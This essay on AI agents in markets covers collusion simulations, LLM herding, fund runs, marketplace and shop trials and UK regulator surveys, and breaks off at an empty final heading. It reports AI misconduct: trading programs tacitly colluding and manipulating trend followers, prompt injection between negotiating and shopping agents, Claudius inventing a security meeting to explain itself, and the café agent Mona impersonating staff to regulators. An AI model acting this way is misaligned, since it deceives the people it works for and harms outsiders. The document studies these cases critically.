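A shop's pricing program can usually see what a competitor charges, but a share trader rarely knows who else is trading or why. It should therefore be harder for trading programs to jointly restrain their trading than for sellers to jointly keep prices high. Simulations show that trading programs can still do it, for two quite different reasons. Researchers have also simulated markets to test whether traders that rely on LLMs would make crashes more likely. The results depend heavily on what information the traders share and which automatic selling rules they follow.

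### Traders that learn to hold back

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which only two speculators know what a security will be worth at the end of each period. Noise traders buy and sell at random, and another group of investors buys more whenever the price drops below its long-run average. A market maker sets the price after seeing the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, but not who placed them.

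Suppose good news makes the security worth $12 more than usual, and every 1,000 units the speculators buy raise the price by $1. If each speculator places the most profitable order it can, given the other's, each buys 4,000 units. The price rises by $8 and each earns $16,000. If each bought only 3,000, the price would rise by $6 and each would earn $18,000. But one that bought 4,500 while the other stuck to 3,000 would earn $20,250, so each has an incentive to buy more. When both buy only 3,000, the price is also less informative, because it reflects $6 of the $12 increase in value rather than $8.

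The researchers had two Q-learning programs act as the speculators. Each program received the current value and the previous period's price and value, then chose among 15 order sizes. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, each time until neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods. When there was little random trading, the programs achieved about 75% of the possible gain from acting as a cartel, which made their profits about 10% higher than competing speculators would earn.

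In these quiet markets, an unusually large price rise after good news is a sign that somebody bought aggressively. To see how the programs reacted to this, the researchers secretly added random orders of different sizes. An order equal to 0.25% of a speculator's usual trade had no effect. After orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15%, both programs traded much more aggressively in the next period, and their profits fell. The increase in aggressiveness was about the same for all three sizes. When the researchers stopped showing the programs the previous price, the extra profit disappeared.

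This is better evidence of punishment than prices recovering after a forced cut, because pricing programs can produce that recovery without punishing anyone. Dou and colleagues also checked small changes to a program's strategy and found none that would have increased its profit. A longer plan might still be profitable, as it was against the pricing programs.

When there was a lot of random trading, neither program could tell much from the previous price about what the other had done. The researchers forced one program to trade aggressively for one period. It made more money at the other's expense, but the other did not respond, and the first then returned to its usual orders. Both were still earning more than speculators would if they competed with each other.

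The cause was a mistake in learning. Suppose a large order earns 10 on average, but random trades make each result either 40 or −20, while a small order always earns 8. If a program moves its estimate halfway towards each new result, one bad result lowers its estimate for the large order from 10 to −5. It switches to small orders and, once it has stopped experimenting, never learns that large orders earn more on average. A good first result would raise the estimate to 25, but the program would then keep placing large orders until a bad result lowered it, so only bad luck has a lasting effect. Both programs end up placing small orders, as a cartel would.

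The researchers call the two causes "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". Either way, prices reflect the security's value less closely, and random orders move them more. In both a quiet market and a noisy one, each speculator earned about 54 per period. The investors who bought on low prices lost the whole 108 in the quiet market; in the noisy one, they lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20. Someone who saw only the speculators' profits could not have told the two markets apart. Hiding past prices would restore competition in the quiet market but do almost nothing in the noisy one, where the programs already ignore them.

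The finance writer Aaron Brown (2025) objects to calling any of this collusion. In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, he counts 322 uses of the word and its variants, and asks how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement. He has a good point about the noisy market, where neither program reacts to the other. But the researchers define collusion by what the traders do and earn, and the choice of word doesn't change how much other investors lose.

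I am more worried that the programs took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to learn. The researchers reply that hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets before using them in real ones. But a firm can't train its program against competitors' secret programs, and when pricing programs faced unfamiliar ones, they at first lost most of their extra profit.

### Programs that plan ahead

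The programs in that study learned from past results but could not plan. Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (2026) describes a second study by the same three researchers, in which the programs can anticipate how a trade today will affect later prices. The market also includes trend followers, who buy because the price has been rising. According to Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, the traders who would normally bet against a wrong price have limited means to do so.

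The programs learned to manipulate the trend followers. Suppose good news raises the value of a share from $100 to $110. The programs buy together at an average of $107 and push the price to $113. Trend followers then take it to $120, and the programs sell to them at an average of $115 as the price falls back to $110. The programs make $8 a share instead of the $3 they would have made by waiting for the price to settle at $110. Goldstein reports that the simpler programs did not do this.

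Such a scheme would be very hard to investigate in a real market. The news was real, the firms never contacted one another, and nobody at any of them had decided to create a bubble. Investigators would need to run the programs to find out that the programs had bought in order to sell to the trend followers.

Goldstein argues that results like these should carry over to real markets better than experiments on people do, because programs can't detect whether they are in a laboratory. That is true of Q-learning programs, but their results also depend on the other traders. A program that behaves identically in both places will still get different results if real trend followers are more cautious than simulated ones. In the first study, changing the amount of random trading changed which explanation accounted for the profits.

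### Copying others and thinking alike

People often worry that AI traders will herd, which means ignoring their own information and copying other traders. Copying can be sensible. Suppose a share costs $50 and will end up worth either $100 or nothing, and each trader has a private tip that is right 70% of the time. Two traders have already bought, apparently because their tips were favorable. A third trader with an unfavorable tip should still buy if the price has not moved, because two favorable tips and one unfavorable one leave a 70% chance that the share is worth $100. The next trader should buy for the same reason, and from then on nobody learns anything new from the purchases. Economists call this an information cascade.

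*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeated an earlier experiment on herding with four LLMs in place of its 32 financial professionals. Depending on the version of the experiment, the LLMs followed their own information in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. Cascades accounted for 0–9% of the LLMs' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'. When the LLMs ignored their own information, they tended to trade against the crowd. Hansen and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve, suggest that wider use of AI advice might lead to fewer bubbles.

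The LLMs learned too little from other traders. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on how to maximise profit, the models sometimes followed the crowd when this was profitable. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that they still missed most of these opportunities and also made more unprofitable cascade trades.

Swapping the colours that marked tips as good or bad was a much smaller change, but it had a bigger effect. When Hansen and Lee used green for good tips and red for bad ones, the models did about as well as with neutral colours. When they used red for good tips and green for bad ones, the models made very few rational decisions, although the instructions explained what each colour meant. A firm that had tested its agent only with the usual colours would not have found this problem.

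Traders can all act the same way without copying each other. Real AI agents, for example, may read the same news and interpret it in the same way. Hansen and Lee deliberately left this possibility out of their experiment, in which each trader received its own tip.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven LLMs the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trading explained by the gap between the price and the true value, then compared what was left. These remainders were more alike among more capable models. Coming from the same company had no detectable effect on how alike two models' remainders were.

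If the remainders are correlated, adding more models reduces the risk only up to a point. The variance of the average of *N* models is

(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

where σ² is the variance of one model's remainder and ρ is the average correlation between models. The first term shrinks as *N* grows, but the second does not. Ross and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.021 for one model and a lower limit of 0.010 for any number of them. With 100 independent models, the variance would have been only about 0.0002.

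This does not mean that better models share more mistakes. The scenarios also varied analysts' opinions and recent price movements, and two good models might react to these in the same way because that reaction is correct. The study also compared only 21 pairs from seven models, so the link between similarity and capability needs a larger test.

Ross and colleagues then put copies of a single model into a market with random traders. The true value of the asset started at 100, jumped to 120 and later dropped to 90. The price stayed closer to the true value when more of the traders were LLMs. In markets without random traders, the average gap between the price and the true value was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model.

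In another version, every agent read eight comments each round, all saying that the value shown was 25–30% too high and that agents should trade on a lower figure. The average gap between price and value rose to five to seven times its size with random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had always traded in the right direction when the comments were mixed, but now did so only 42% of the time.

The agents may have gone wrong partly by following an instruction in the comments. Each market also contained copies of only one model, so this part of the study cannot show whether different companies' best models would fail together. It does show that a shared source of information can make traders distort prices they would otherwise correct. Human traders who all trusted the same false newspaper might do no better, but the researchers did not test this.

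So the two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. An LLM that relies on its own reading of the news helps steady the market if other agents have different information, but not if all the agents have read the same false report. An owner could check every trade an agent made and find no sign of copying, even though the agent had taken part in a rush to buy or sell.

### Withdrawing money from a fund

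Investors in a fund have a stronger reason to care what others do. Suppose each can withdraw $1 now or wait and get $1.20. If half of the others withdraw, the fund will have to sell investments at low prices to pay them, and anyone who waits will get only $0.80. Everyone should wait if the investments are very good and withdraw if they are very bad. In between, each investor's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do.

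*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compares how Q-learning programs and LLMs choose whether to withdraw or stay. Both chose sensibly when the right choice was clear. In the less clear cases, the Q-learning programs settled on a cut-off and acted together, while LLMs with identical instructions formed different expectations about one another, so some withdrew and others stayed.

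The researchers then added a risk that the fund's investments would fail, without changing the average return. In the example, waiting might pay $1.50 four times out of five and nothing otherwise, which still averages $1.20. The LLMs worked out the average and behaved as before. The Q-learning programs withdrew even from strong funds, because they had stopped waiting after a few bad results. A similar mistake made trading programs avoid large orders in noisy markets, which raised their profits, but here it can empty a healthy fund.

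The LLMs became more consistent when each received a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the fund's strength instead of the exact figure. An investor with a low estimate can guess that others probably have low estimates too, which gives it some basis for predicting what they will do.

I would be more cautious than the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's question-and-answer article about the study (2025), which concludes that LLMs are the safer choice if the main aim is financial stability. A fund manager deciding how much cash to keep for withdrawals may find it harder to prepare for investors who disagree unpredictably than for those with a known cut-off. Anand and colleagues explain the disagreement by what the models wrote about their expectations before choosing. This is plausible, but the written reasons may not have determined the choices.

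### When many portfolios sell at once

The rules imposed on an AI agent may matter more than its underlying model. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a market in which AI agents manage the savings of many clients. Half of the agents sell shares when prices become too volatile, and 30% halve a client's holdings of risky assets after a loss of more than 15%. Such rules can protect a client, but if many agents apply them at once, their sales push prices down for everyone.

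Suppose that bad news lowers share prices by 2%. The agents respond by selling, which lowers prices by another 1%, and this triggers further sales that lower them by 0.5%. If each round is half as large as the one before, the total fall is

2% / (1 − 0.5) = 4%

The rules multiply the first fall by 1/(1 − κ), where κ is the size of each round relative to the previous one. If κ is 0.8, the multiplier is 5 and the 2% fall becomes 10%. In this simple version, κ rises in proportion to the share of the market that the agents manage. If their share doubled and raised κ from 0.4 to 0.8, the multiplier would triple, from about 1.7 to 5. If κ were 1 or more, the selling would never die out.

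The full simulation is less prone to runaway falls, because selling four times as much only doubles the effect on the price. Even when Kohli made the effect proportional to the amount sold and gave every agent a selling rule, the estimated κ reached only 0.06, which would make a fall about 6% larger. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from agents reacting to the same turbulence rather than to one another's selling.

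Kohli measured the damage by the worst 1% of five-day periods. When agents managed 1% of the market, their trading lowered prices by at least 0.62% in those periods. This rose to 1.41% when they managed 5% and 2.16% at 15%. Agents that checked portfolios daily and traded immediately did roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much damage as traditional automated advisers that reviewed each client once a month, even though both held the same views about shares.

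In this model, the danger from AI traders is greatest in fast crashes. In a replay of the 2020 crash, agents managing 10% of the market deepened a fall of about 40% by another 8.6 percentage points. In a replay of 2008, they made the fall slightly smaller because they sold early and had started buying again before prices reached the bottom.

Kohli combined Ross and colleagues' estimate of how alike LLMs are with the market shares of today's chatbots, and calculated that the views of any number of clients' agents would be only about as varied as those of two independent investors. Spreading the clients evenly across ten AI companies did not reduce the worst selling. Different views mostly lead agents to move money from one share to another, while the selling rules make them take it out of shares altogether. Giving agents different selling thresholds cut the damage by about half.

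Using models from several companies reduced the price drop when one company's model received a false signal. The signal lowered prices by 1.05% when 80% of the agents used that model and by 0.19% when 10% did.

These results also suggest that a supervisor could predict damage much better by tracking the agents' combined trades than by watching volatility alone. In one simulated decade, yearly volatility was 19.5% without any agents and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market, so someone who watched only volatility would have noticed nothing. An index based mainly on the agents' combined trades predicted more than half of the variation in later damage across simulated markets that Kohli had not used to fit it. The supervisor would need to add up trades from competing companies, but would not have to understand why any agent had traded.

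The 2020 figure is an illustration rather than a forecast. Kohli's agents are formulas, not LLMs, and no trader in the simulation looks for bargains when forced selling makes shares cheap. In a real crash, bargain hunters might limit the damage, or they might expect the agents to sell and sell first.

### How closely simulated traders resemble real ones

The best-known test of whether traders create bubbles gives every trader the information needed to calculate an asset's value. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with groups of 20 identical LLM agents and, for comparison, 19 groups of people. The asset paid 0.7 per period on average and cash earned 5%, so the asset was worth 0.7 / 0.05 = 14 throughout.

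People typically let the asset's price drift far above its true value of 14. The average human price missed that value by about 21, based on the square root of the researchers' mean squared error. The same calculation gives about 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5 for GPT-3.5, which had the largest errors of the six models. GPT-3.5 and Grok-2 produced small bubbles, and Gemini 1.5 Pro priced the asset too low. When the researchers mixed all six models, prices stayed near 14 in two of three markets, and a bubble formed in the third. They concluded that LLMs should not replace people in such experiments.

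In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) found that their LLM traders behaved much more like people. The traders expected recent price movements to continue, and they showed the disposition effect, selling winning investments too soon and keeping losing ones too long. Changing their instructions made bubbles considerably larger or smaller. Whether LLMs create bubbles therefore depends on which model a firm uses and what it has told the model to do.

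Firms' own trading agents may differ from the agents in all of these experiments. A firm can give its agent private data, risk limits and a long record of earlier trades, while most of the experiments used general-purpose models with a page or two of instructions. Hansen and Lee tested Claude 3.5 and 3.7, which are far less capable than the models available in late 2026. If similarity grows with capability, the newer models may act more alike, though they may also be better at recognising a false report.

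The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank have begun to build a simulation in *Project Logos* (2026). They plan to compare LLM portfolio managers with ones that follow fixed rules, and to look for conditions that make the managers' decisions more or less alike. BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026 and had not published any results.

A supervisor with such a simulation could change one detail, such as a false report or a selling threshold, and run the whole market again. That could show which combinations of agents are dangerous before anyone uses them with real money. The simulation would explain a particular crash only if the supervisor also knew which models the firms had used, what instructions they gave the agents, and what the agents had read before the crash.

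## Trials of agents that bargain and run shops for people

When agents trade people's belongings or run actual shops, researchers can ask the people they work for whether they are satisfied. Simulations don't allow this because simulated traders have no real principals. In the trials so far, people quickly noticed absurd decisions, such as an order of eggs for a café that had no way to cook them, but they had much more trouble noticing that an agent had got them a slightly worse price.

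### The same bike at two prices

In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees of the AI company Anthropic let its Claude models buy and sell belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each person had a $100 budget. The agents then posted listings and haggled in plain English on the company's chat system, without asking anyone to approve a deal. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one that got an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The employees then met to hand over the goods.

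Anthropic ran the market four times at once but carried out the deals from only one run, in which everyone had an agent based on Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In two of the other runs, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Many items sold in more than one run, so the researchers could compare the prices each model got for the same item. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. On average, Opus sold an item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought one for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. People also completed about two more deals when they had Opus.

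With 186 deals among 69 people, the average participant made about 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases. At that rate, having the weaker agent would cost someone

2.7 × ($2.68 + $2.45) ≈ $14

as well as the deals it failed to make. This may be a little high, because Opus may have found better opportunities as well as bargaining better. Nobody actually lost this money, since everyone had Opus in the run that counted.

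Before revealing which of the four runs was real, Anthropic showed participants their results from each and asked what they thought. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Among the people who ranked their results, 28 had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. Seventeen of them preferred their Opus results, and 11 preferred their Haiku results.

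Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. The evidence for this is weaker than for the price gap. A split of 17 to 11 could easily happen by chance if people had no preference, but it could happen just as easily if two-thirds of people generally preferred the results from Opus. Participants also ranked whole bundles of goods, so someone might sensibly choose the run that got them a book they wanted over the one that earned them another $10.

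However, these participants could see four sets of results side by side, which ordinary customers would not be able to do. A seller whose only agent sold the bike for $38 would have no $65 sale to compare it with.

### Whether instructions help

Some participants in Project Deal asked their agents to bargain aggressively, and the items they sold went for about $6 more. But these sellers had also asked for higher prices in their interviews, which explained almost all of the difference. Once the researchers allowed for that, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. A seller who saw only the extra $6 could easily credit her instructions. One who was disappointed to get $38 for her bike might think she should have told her agent to bargain harder, and never suspect that the model it ran on had affected the price.

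*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, describes a much larger study, which found that instructions do matter. Entrants in a competition run from MIT wrote and refined instructions for negotiating agents, which then faced one another in more than 180,000 negotiations over invented deals. Warm agents, which expressed gratitude and asked questions, reached more agreements and did better overall. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming a large share of what was at stake, but they tended to have longer conversations, which more often ended without a deal.

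Differences between the two studies may explain their findings. The competition's entrants worked on their instructions to win, whereas Anthropic's employees mentioned a bargaining style in a short interview. With only 69 people, Anthropic could also have missed a modest effect. The company cites a study by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) in which people's instructions and demographic characteristics affected how well their agents did. A person might therefore get a worse deal because of the model, her instructions or the other side's instructions, and she couldn't tell which from the final price.

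Some of the competition's agents also used prompt injection, which means putting text into an ordinary message so that the other side's model follows it as an instruction. Suppose a seller will accept as little as $50 for a lamp, and a buyer would pay $70. If the buyer's agent tricks the seller's agent into revealing the $50 limit, the seller will see a sale at $50, a price she had approved in advance. She would need to read the conversation to learn that anything had gone wrong. The competition can't show whether people would read it, because the entrants had no goods of their own at stake.

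### Taking the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by Microsoft Research, tests agents that must find a seller as well as bargain with one. In this simulated market, customers' agents look for businesses such as restaurants and builders, exchange messages with them, compare offers and pay. The main experiments used 100 invented customers and 300 invented businesses. Because the researchers had a record of what each customer wanted and what each business charged, they could calculate the best available deal and how far each agent fell short of it.

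The best models came close to the ideal result when the search tool gave them the right businesses to consider. They did much worse when they had to search on their own or choose from a longer list. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer.

A customer might ask her agent to book a table for four with outdoor seating. The first restaurant to answer offers dinner for $90, the second offers the same dinner for $70, and the agent books the first. She gets the meal she asked for at a price she can afford, so she has no obvious reason to complain. The restaurants learn to spend money on answering faster. Stock exchanges created a similar incentive by processing orders one at a time, but here it comes from the agents' habit of taking the first offer, which a customer could remove by making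 her agent wait for several.

The researchers also let businesses cheat, for example by inventing awards, claiming that a competitor had given people food poisoning, or using prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt. GPT-4o and two smaller models sent all their payments to the dishonest businesses when exposed to the strongest injections. Those models are old, so their failures are weak evidence of how easily the latest ones can be fooled. But a customer who owned one of the vulnerable agents in 2025 could not have discovered the weakness by watching it deal with honest sellers.

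### Claudius and its successors

An agent's mistakes are easier to see when it runs a shop. In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop had a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payments. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock and set the prices. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, according to Anthropic.

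Claudius also claimed to be a person wearing a blue blazer. Its notes then described a meeting at which Anthropic's security staff told it that somebody had altered it to believe this as an April Fool's joke. The meeting never happened, so anyone who relied on the agent's explanation would have been misled about the cause. Anthropic could not fully explain why the episode began or stopped.

In the second phase, reported in December 2025, the companies gave Claudius newer models, better tools for tracking costs and customers, and an AI "CEO" called Seymour Cash. The shop became profitable, and weeks with negative margins largely ended, according to The Decoder. Anthropic thought that making the agent follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, had helped more than the AI boss. That is plausible, but the model, tools and procedures all changed, so the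 shop's accounts alone cannot show which change mattered most.

The improvement did not carry over to a less friendly setting. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts that when Andon Labs installed a similar vending machine at The Wall Street Journal, reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock. An owner whose shop has done well with honest customers may not know how it would cope with people determined to cheat it.

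### A café that ordered too many gloves

In April 2026 Andon Labs put an agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café in Stockholm. People make the coffee, while the agent hires staff, orders stock and deals with suppliers. The café started with a budget of about $21,000. By May it had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of the budget left, though much of the spending was on one-time setup costs (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). Journalists drew opposite conclusions from these first weeks. PYMNTS ran the headline *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, while *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) described an agent that was driving the café out of business.

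The staff easily spotted the agent's mistakes because the unneeded goods were delivered to the café. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, 6,000 napkins, and 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. The barista Kajetan Grzelczak put the useless purchases on a "wall of shame" behind the counter. A screen in the café also shows its revenue and bank balance as they change, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, so customers can see how the business is doing too.

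The causes of the agent's mistakes were harder to find. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suggested that the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, was to blame. When old orders dropped out of it, the agent could no longer take them into account. This fits the bread, which the agent ordered in excess on some days and too late on others. It doesn't fit the eggs, because the agent apparently lacked information about the kitchen's equipment. When the staff said they couldn't cook eggs, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode.

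The agent seems to have had a reason for ordering the canned tomatoes, which Petersson also blamed on the context window. Andon Labs' blog, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, reports that fresh tomatoes kept spoiling and the agent ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches instead. This was a bad solution to a real problem, and a better memory might not have prevented it. Andon Labs could test Petersson's explanation by giving the agent a complete list of its earlier orders and asking it to plan the same week again.

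*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many of those days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. A human manager with so few customers would probably lose money too. Without a similar café run by a person, it is hard to tell how much of the loss came from bad management and how much from the location or from customers who came once for the novelty.

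The agent also harmed people outside the business. In its first two weeks it impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. Willison objects to experiments that burden outsiders who never agreed to take part. The café's screen would not show an official's wasted time, so a principal who judged the agent by its balance would miss this harm.

### A dismissal in San Francisco

Andon Labs' other shop, Andon Market, also opened in April 2026. The company gave $100,000 to Luna, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and told it to open a store in San Francisco and make a profit. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By August the shop had made sales but no profit. When SFGate visited in September, it found no customers and a business that was losing money fast.

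In August the company dismissed one of the shop's employees, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) explains in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the agent had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and had kept issuing warnings and arranging extra training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and then assess whether the worker was still a good fit. People at the company reviewed the recommendation before carrying it out.

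Andon Labs had the agent's logs, guessed what was missing and reminded the agent of the policy, after which it made a different decision. This was not a controlled experiment, because the company also asked the agent a pointed question about the worker's future, which might have produced the same recommendation without the reminder. Andon Labs could have separated the two effects by asking one copy of the agent the question and giving another copy the reminder. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

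Andon Labs formally employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay, so no one's livelihood depends on the agent alone. The company also has unusual reasons to keep a failing manager. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) calls the shop a marketing tool for Andon Labs, which is partly true, since every strange decision brings publicity. An ordinary shopkeeper would have replaced the agent or closed the shop. The losses are therefore evidence against the idea that firms already have to delegate everything to compete, at least in small shops. However, the office shop went from losses to profit within a year.

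### Contracts with Walmart's suppliers

Large companies already use software to negotiate some contracts, in a much narrower way. In 2021 Walmart's Canadian business tried a chatbot from Pactum on 89 suppliers of things that Walmart uses rather than sells. Big buyers often give small suppliers standard terms because negotiating with each one would take too much staff time. The chatbot could discuss terms such as discounts, payment dates and how much notice Walmart must give before ending a contract.

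*How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, a 2022 Harvard Business Review article written partly by Walmart managers, reports that a chatbot reached deals with 64% of the suppliers in a trial, in an average of 11 days. Walmart saved 1.5% on average and got more time to pay. In 2023 the company told Bloomberg that the chatbot was reaching deals with 68% of the suppliers it approached and saving 3%. These are Walmart's own figures, and they don't show whether a human buyer would have negotiated better terms.

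People at Walmart decide in advance what the chatbot may offer and what it should ask for in return, and someone at the supplier decides whether to accept. Both sides can therefore read the few terms being negotiated. This makes the arrangement far easier to supervise than Project Deal, where nobody approved anything once the bargaining started. In the Canadian trial, 83% of suppliers found the system easy to use.

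That figure is weak evidence of whether the suppliers got a good deal. Suppose a supplier gives Walmart a 2% discount in exchange for 60 days' notice, and the chatbot would have accepted 1%. On a $200,000 contract, the supplier has given up $2,000 without ever knowing it. The same thing can happen with a human buyer, but software that negotiates with hundreds of suppliers can collect far more evidence about what they will accept than any one supplier can collect about the software.

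The clearest way to detect such a loss is to have a second agent negotiate for the same person, as Anthropic did in Project Deal. The trial showed that this comparison can reveal differences that satisfaction surveys miss. But it lasted a week, and the sellers had already told their agents what they thought their belongings were worth, so it cannot show how well someone would judge a price after ten years of letting an agent do it.

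## What firms and supervisors say they use and understand

Few financial firms seem to have let AI agents act largely on their own so far. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, published their fourth survey of AI, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 105 firms answered the detailed questions and 80% of them had deployed agents, but 2%, or about two firms, had agents that could start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time.

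Most of the agents give people information or advice. About 46% of firms had agents that could act within fixed rules, and 22% had agents that needed a person's approval for certain actions. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers.

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times story from November. In *Agents of change*, a speech she gave in June as a Bank of England official, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. She also said that shoppers and merchants had mainly used agents for recommendations, and that people still made the purchases. Research for the FCA found that 16% of consumers used AI for their personal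 finances, and that people worried more as the AI took on more control.

Brokers' routing programs and market makers' quoting programs place trades all day without human approval, but a firm might not count them as AI agents, especially if they follow fixed rules. The survey therefore shows how far firms have handed decisions to the newest kind of software, but provides little information about the older kinds that caused the market disruptions of 2010 and 2012. Its results don't imply that people place most trades by hand.

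### Two per cent of what

The previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), also gave a figure of 2% for full autonomy. That figure was a share of all the uses of AI that firms reported, whereas the later one is a share of firms, so comparing them does not show whether full autonomy became more common in the two years between. If every firm had 50 uses of AI, exactly one of them fully autonomous, the share would be 2% of uses but 100% of firms. The 2024 figure also covered every kind of AI, including the statistical models that banks use to detect fraud.

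Both surveys may also have missed the firms that matter most. The 2026 survey was voluntary (Berchem, 2026, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*). Firms that are proud of their AI may be more willing to answer, while a small trading firm with an unusually independent agent has little reason to describe it to its regulator. With 105 firms, one or two more answers from firms with such agents would have noticeably changed the 2% figure.

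Forecasts of adoption are no more consistent. The research firm Gartner predicted that 40% of financial firms would be using agents by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). The British survey found twice that share months before that date. Gartner's forecast covered a different group of firms and may have used a stricter definition of an agent.

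### What firms mean by understanding

In 2024, 46% of firms told the Bank of England and the FCA that they had only a "partial understanding" of the AI they used, and 34% claimed a "complete understanding". These percentages are of firms that used AI or planned to within three years, so they include a few that were not yet using it.

A firm's claim to understand its AI completely is hard to interpret, because firms graded themselves and nobody checked whether they could explain a particular decision. The claim might be true of a firm that uses AI only to sort invoices. But a firm that reports partial understanding may have examined its systems more closely than one that reports complete understanding, so a fall in the number reporting complete understanding would not necessarily be bad news.

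In 2024, 81% of firms using AI applied at least one method to explain their models, and 64% used Shapley values, which measure how much each input contributed to a model's output across every combination of inputs.

Suppose a bank's fraud model gives an ordinary payment a risk score of 10, and the bank declines anything above 40. A foreign seller alone raises the score to 30, an unusually large amount alone raises it to 20, and the two together raise it to 70. The foreign seller adds 20 points if it is counted first and 50 if it is counted after the large amount, so its Shapley value is the average, 35. The large amount adds 10 points if counted first and 40 if counted second, so its value is 25. The two values add up to the full 60-point rise.

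A customer whose payment scored 70 might ask whether a smaller one would have gone through. An employee who subtracted the amount's Shapley value of 25 would get 45 and say no. But the smaller payment would have scored 30, and the bank would have approved it. Shapley values correctly divide the credit for a score among the inputs, but they don't show what would have changed the decision. The employee could have found that out by running the model again with a smaller amount.

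### Models from outside suppliers

The Bank attributed the partial understanding largely to models that firms had bought from other companies. Outside suppliers provided 17% of the uses of AI that firms reported in 2022 and a third in 2024. In 2026 they provided 39% of systems. Their share of the systems that firms considered highly important rose from 35% in 2024 to 53% in 2026.

The 2026 survey asked firms about these systems directly. 凤凰网 reports that only 24% said they understood them in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances that they were safe. The 24% is not directly comparable with the 34% from 2024, because the earlier question covered all of a firm's AI and the later one covered only the AI it had bought. But the new figure supports the Bank's explanation of the old one.

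A firm can use a bought model sensibly without knowing how it was built, just as an airline can use an engine it couldn't design. The firm can change an input and see whether the output changes. But it usually cannot inspect the training data or find out why the supplier's latest version gives different outputs from the one it tested. If the supplier has withdrawn the earlier version, the firm cannot rerun decisions made with it.

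In the 2026 survey, 34% of firms said that limited transparency had constrained their use of outside AI. While 94% had a company-wide AI policy or set of standards, only about half reported monitoring their systems continuously or reviewing them periodically.

Because firms rely on the same few suppliers, an update to one supplier's model could surprise ten banks at once, even if each bank understood its own use of the model. The three largest suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported in 2026. In 2024, the latest year with a comparable figure for models, the top three model suppliers accounted for 44% of those that firms named, up from 18% in 2022.

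### What central bankers expect

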